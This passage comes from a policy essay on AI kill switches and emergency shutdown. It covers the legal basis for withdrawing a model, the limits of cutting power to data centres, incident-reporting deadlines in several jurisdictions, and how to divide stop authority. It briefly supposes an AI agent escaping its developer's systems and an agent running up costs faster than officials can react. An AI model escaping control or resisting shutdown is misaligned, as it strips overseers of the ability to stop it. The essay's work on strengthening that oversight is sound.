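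Others object to the use of export controls. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls them the fastest and least accountable instrument the government had. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. The department probably relied on a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. He wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic says it also supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that a law makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

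The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes any legal mandate. Attackers will try to reach any switch that officials can reach, as they did with the safety controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant. But companies can already withdraw their own models, so that danger would exist even without a law.

Legal authority is also useless without a way to carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines cutting the electricity and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do it quickly within the law. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also not know which building to cut off, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connections.

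*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what an official would need to know before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop someone misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped its developer's systems may require several broader measures at once, each controlled by a different company.

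Officials may learn of an incident too late to do much about it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines. California gives developers 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York gives 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. These deadlines are suitable for investigating an incident or deciding on a recall, but they are too slow for stopping an agent that is spending money by the minute, so somebody closer to the agent has to stop it.

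China has gone further in planning the response. Zhang and colleagues describe official guidelines that sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. In contrast, in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control, that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. They also want protection for employees who raise the alarm, which matters because much of the early evidence will be inside the companies.

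The *c*/*L* rule suggests a way to divide the authority. If a mistaken step would do little harm, the person or program nearest the agent should be able to take it alone. At the hospital, that means a program can freeze payments to new suppliers automatically, and the engineer can require approvals on her own authority. A full stop is far more disruptive, but requiring a manager's permission would delay it when speed matters most. The hospital should let the engineer order one by herself, and give her the estimated costs and losses in advance so that she doesn't have to guess them at 2 a.m. After ordering the stop, she should phone the manager, who can arrange extra staff.

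A government that orders a model's withdrawal places a much larger burden on people who can't see its evidence. It could still act within hours if the order were temporary. The order could, for example, lapse after three days unless officials showed an independent technical reviewer that the danger was real and that withdrawing the model would reduce it. Such a reviewer could have examined Amazon's report and the comparison with other models by about June 15, 2026. The reviewer would need expertise and access to secret material, and might still be wrong. Wrongly letting the order lapse would put a dangerous model back in use, so the reviewer should also be able to extend the order for only part of the service, such as requests about hacking, and restore the rest.
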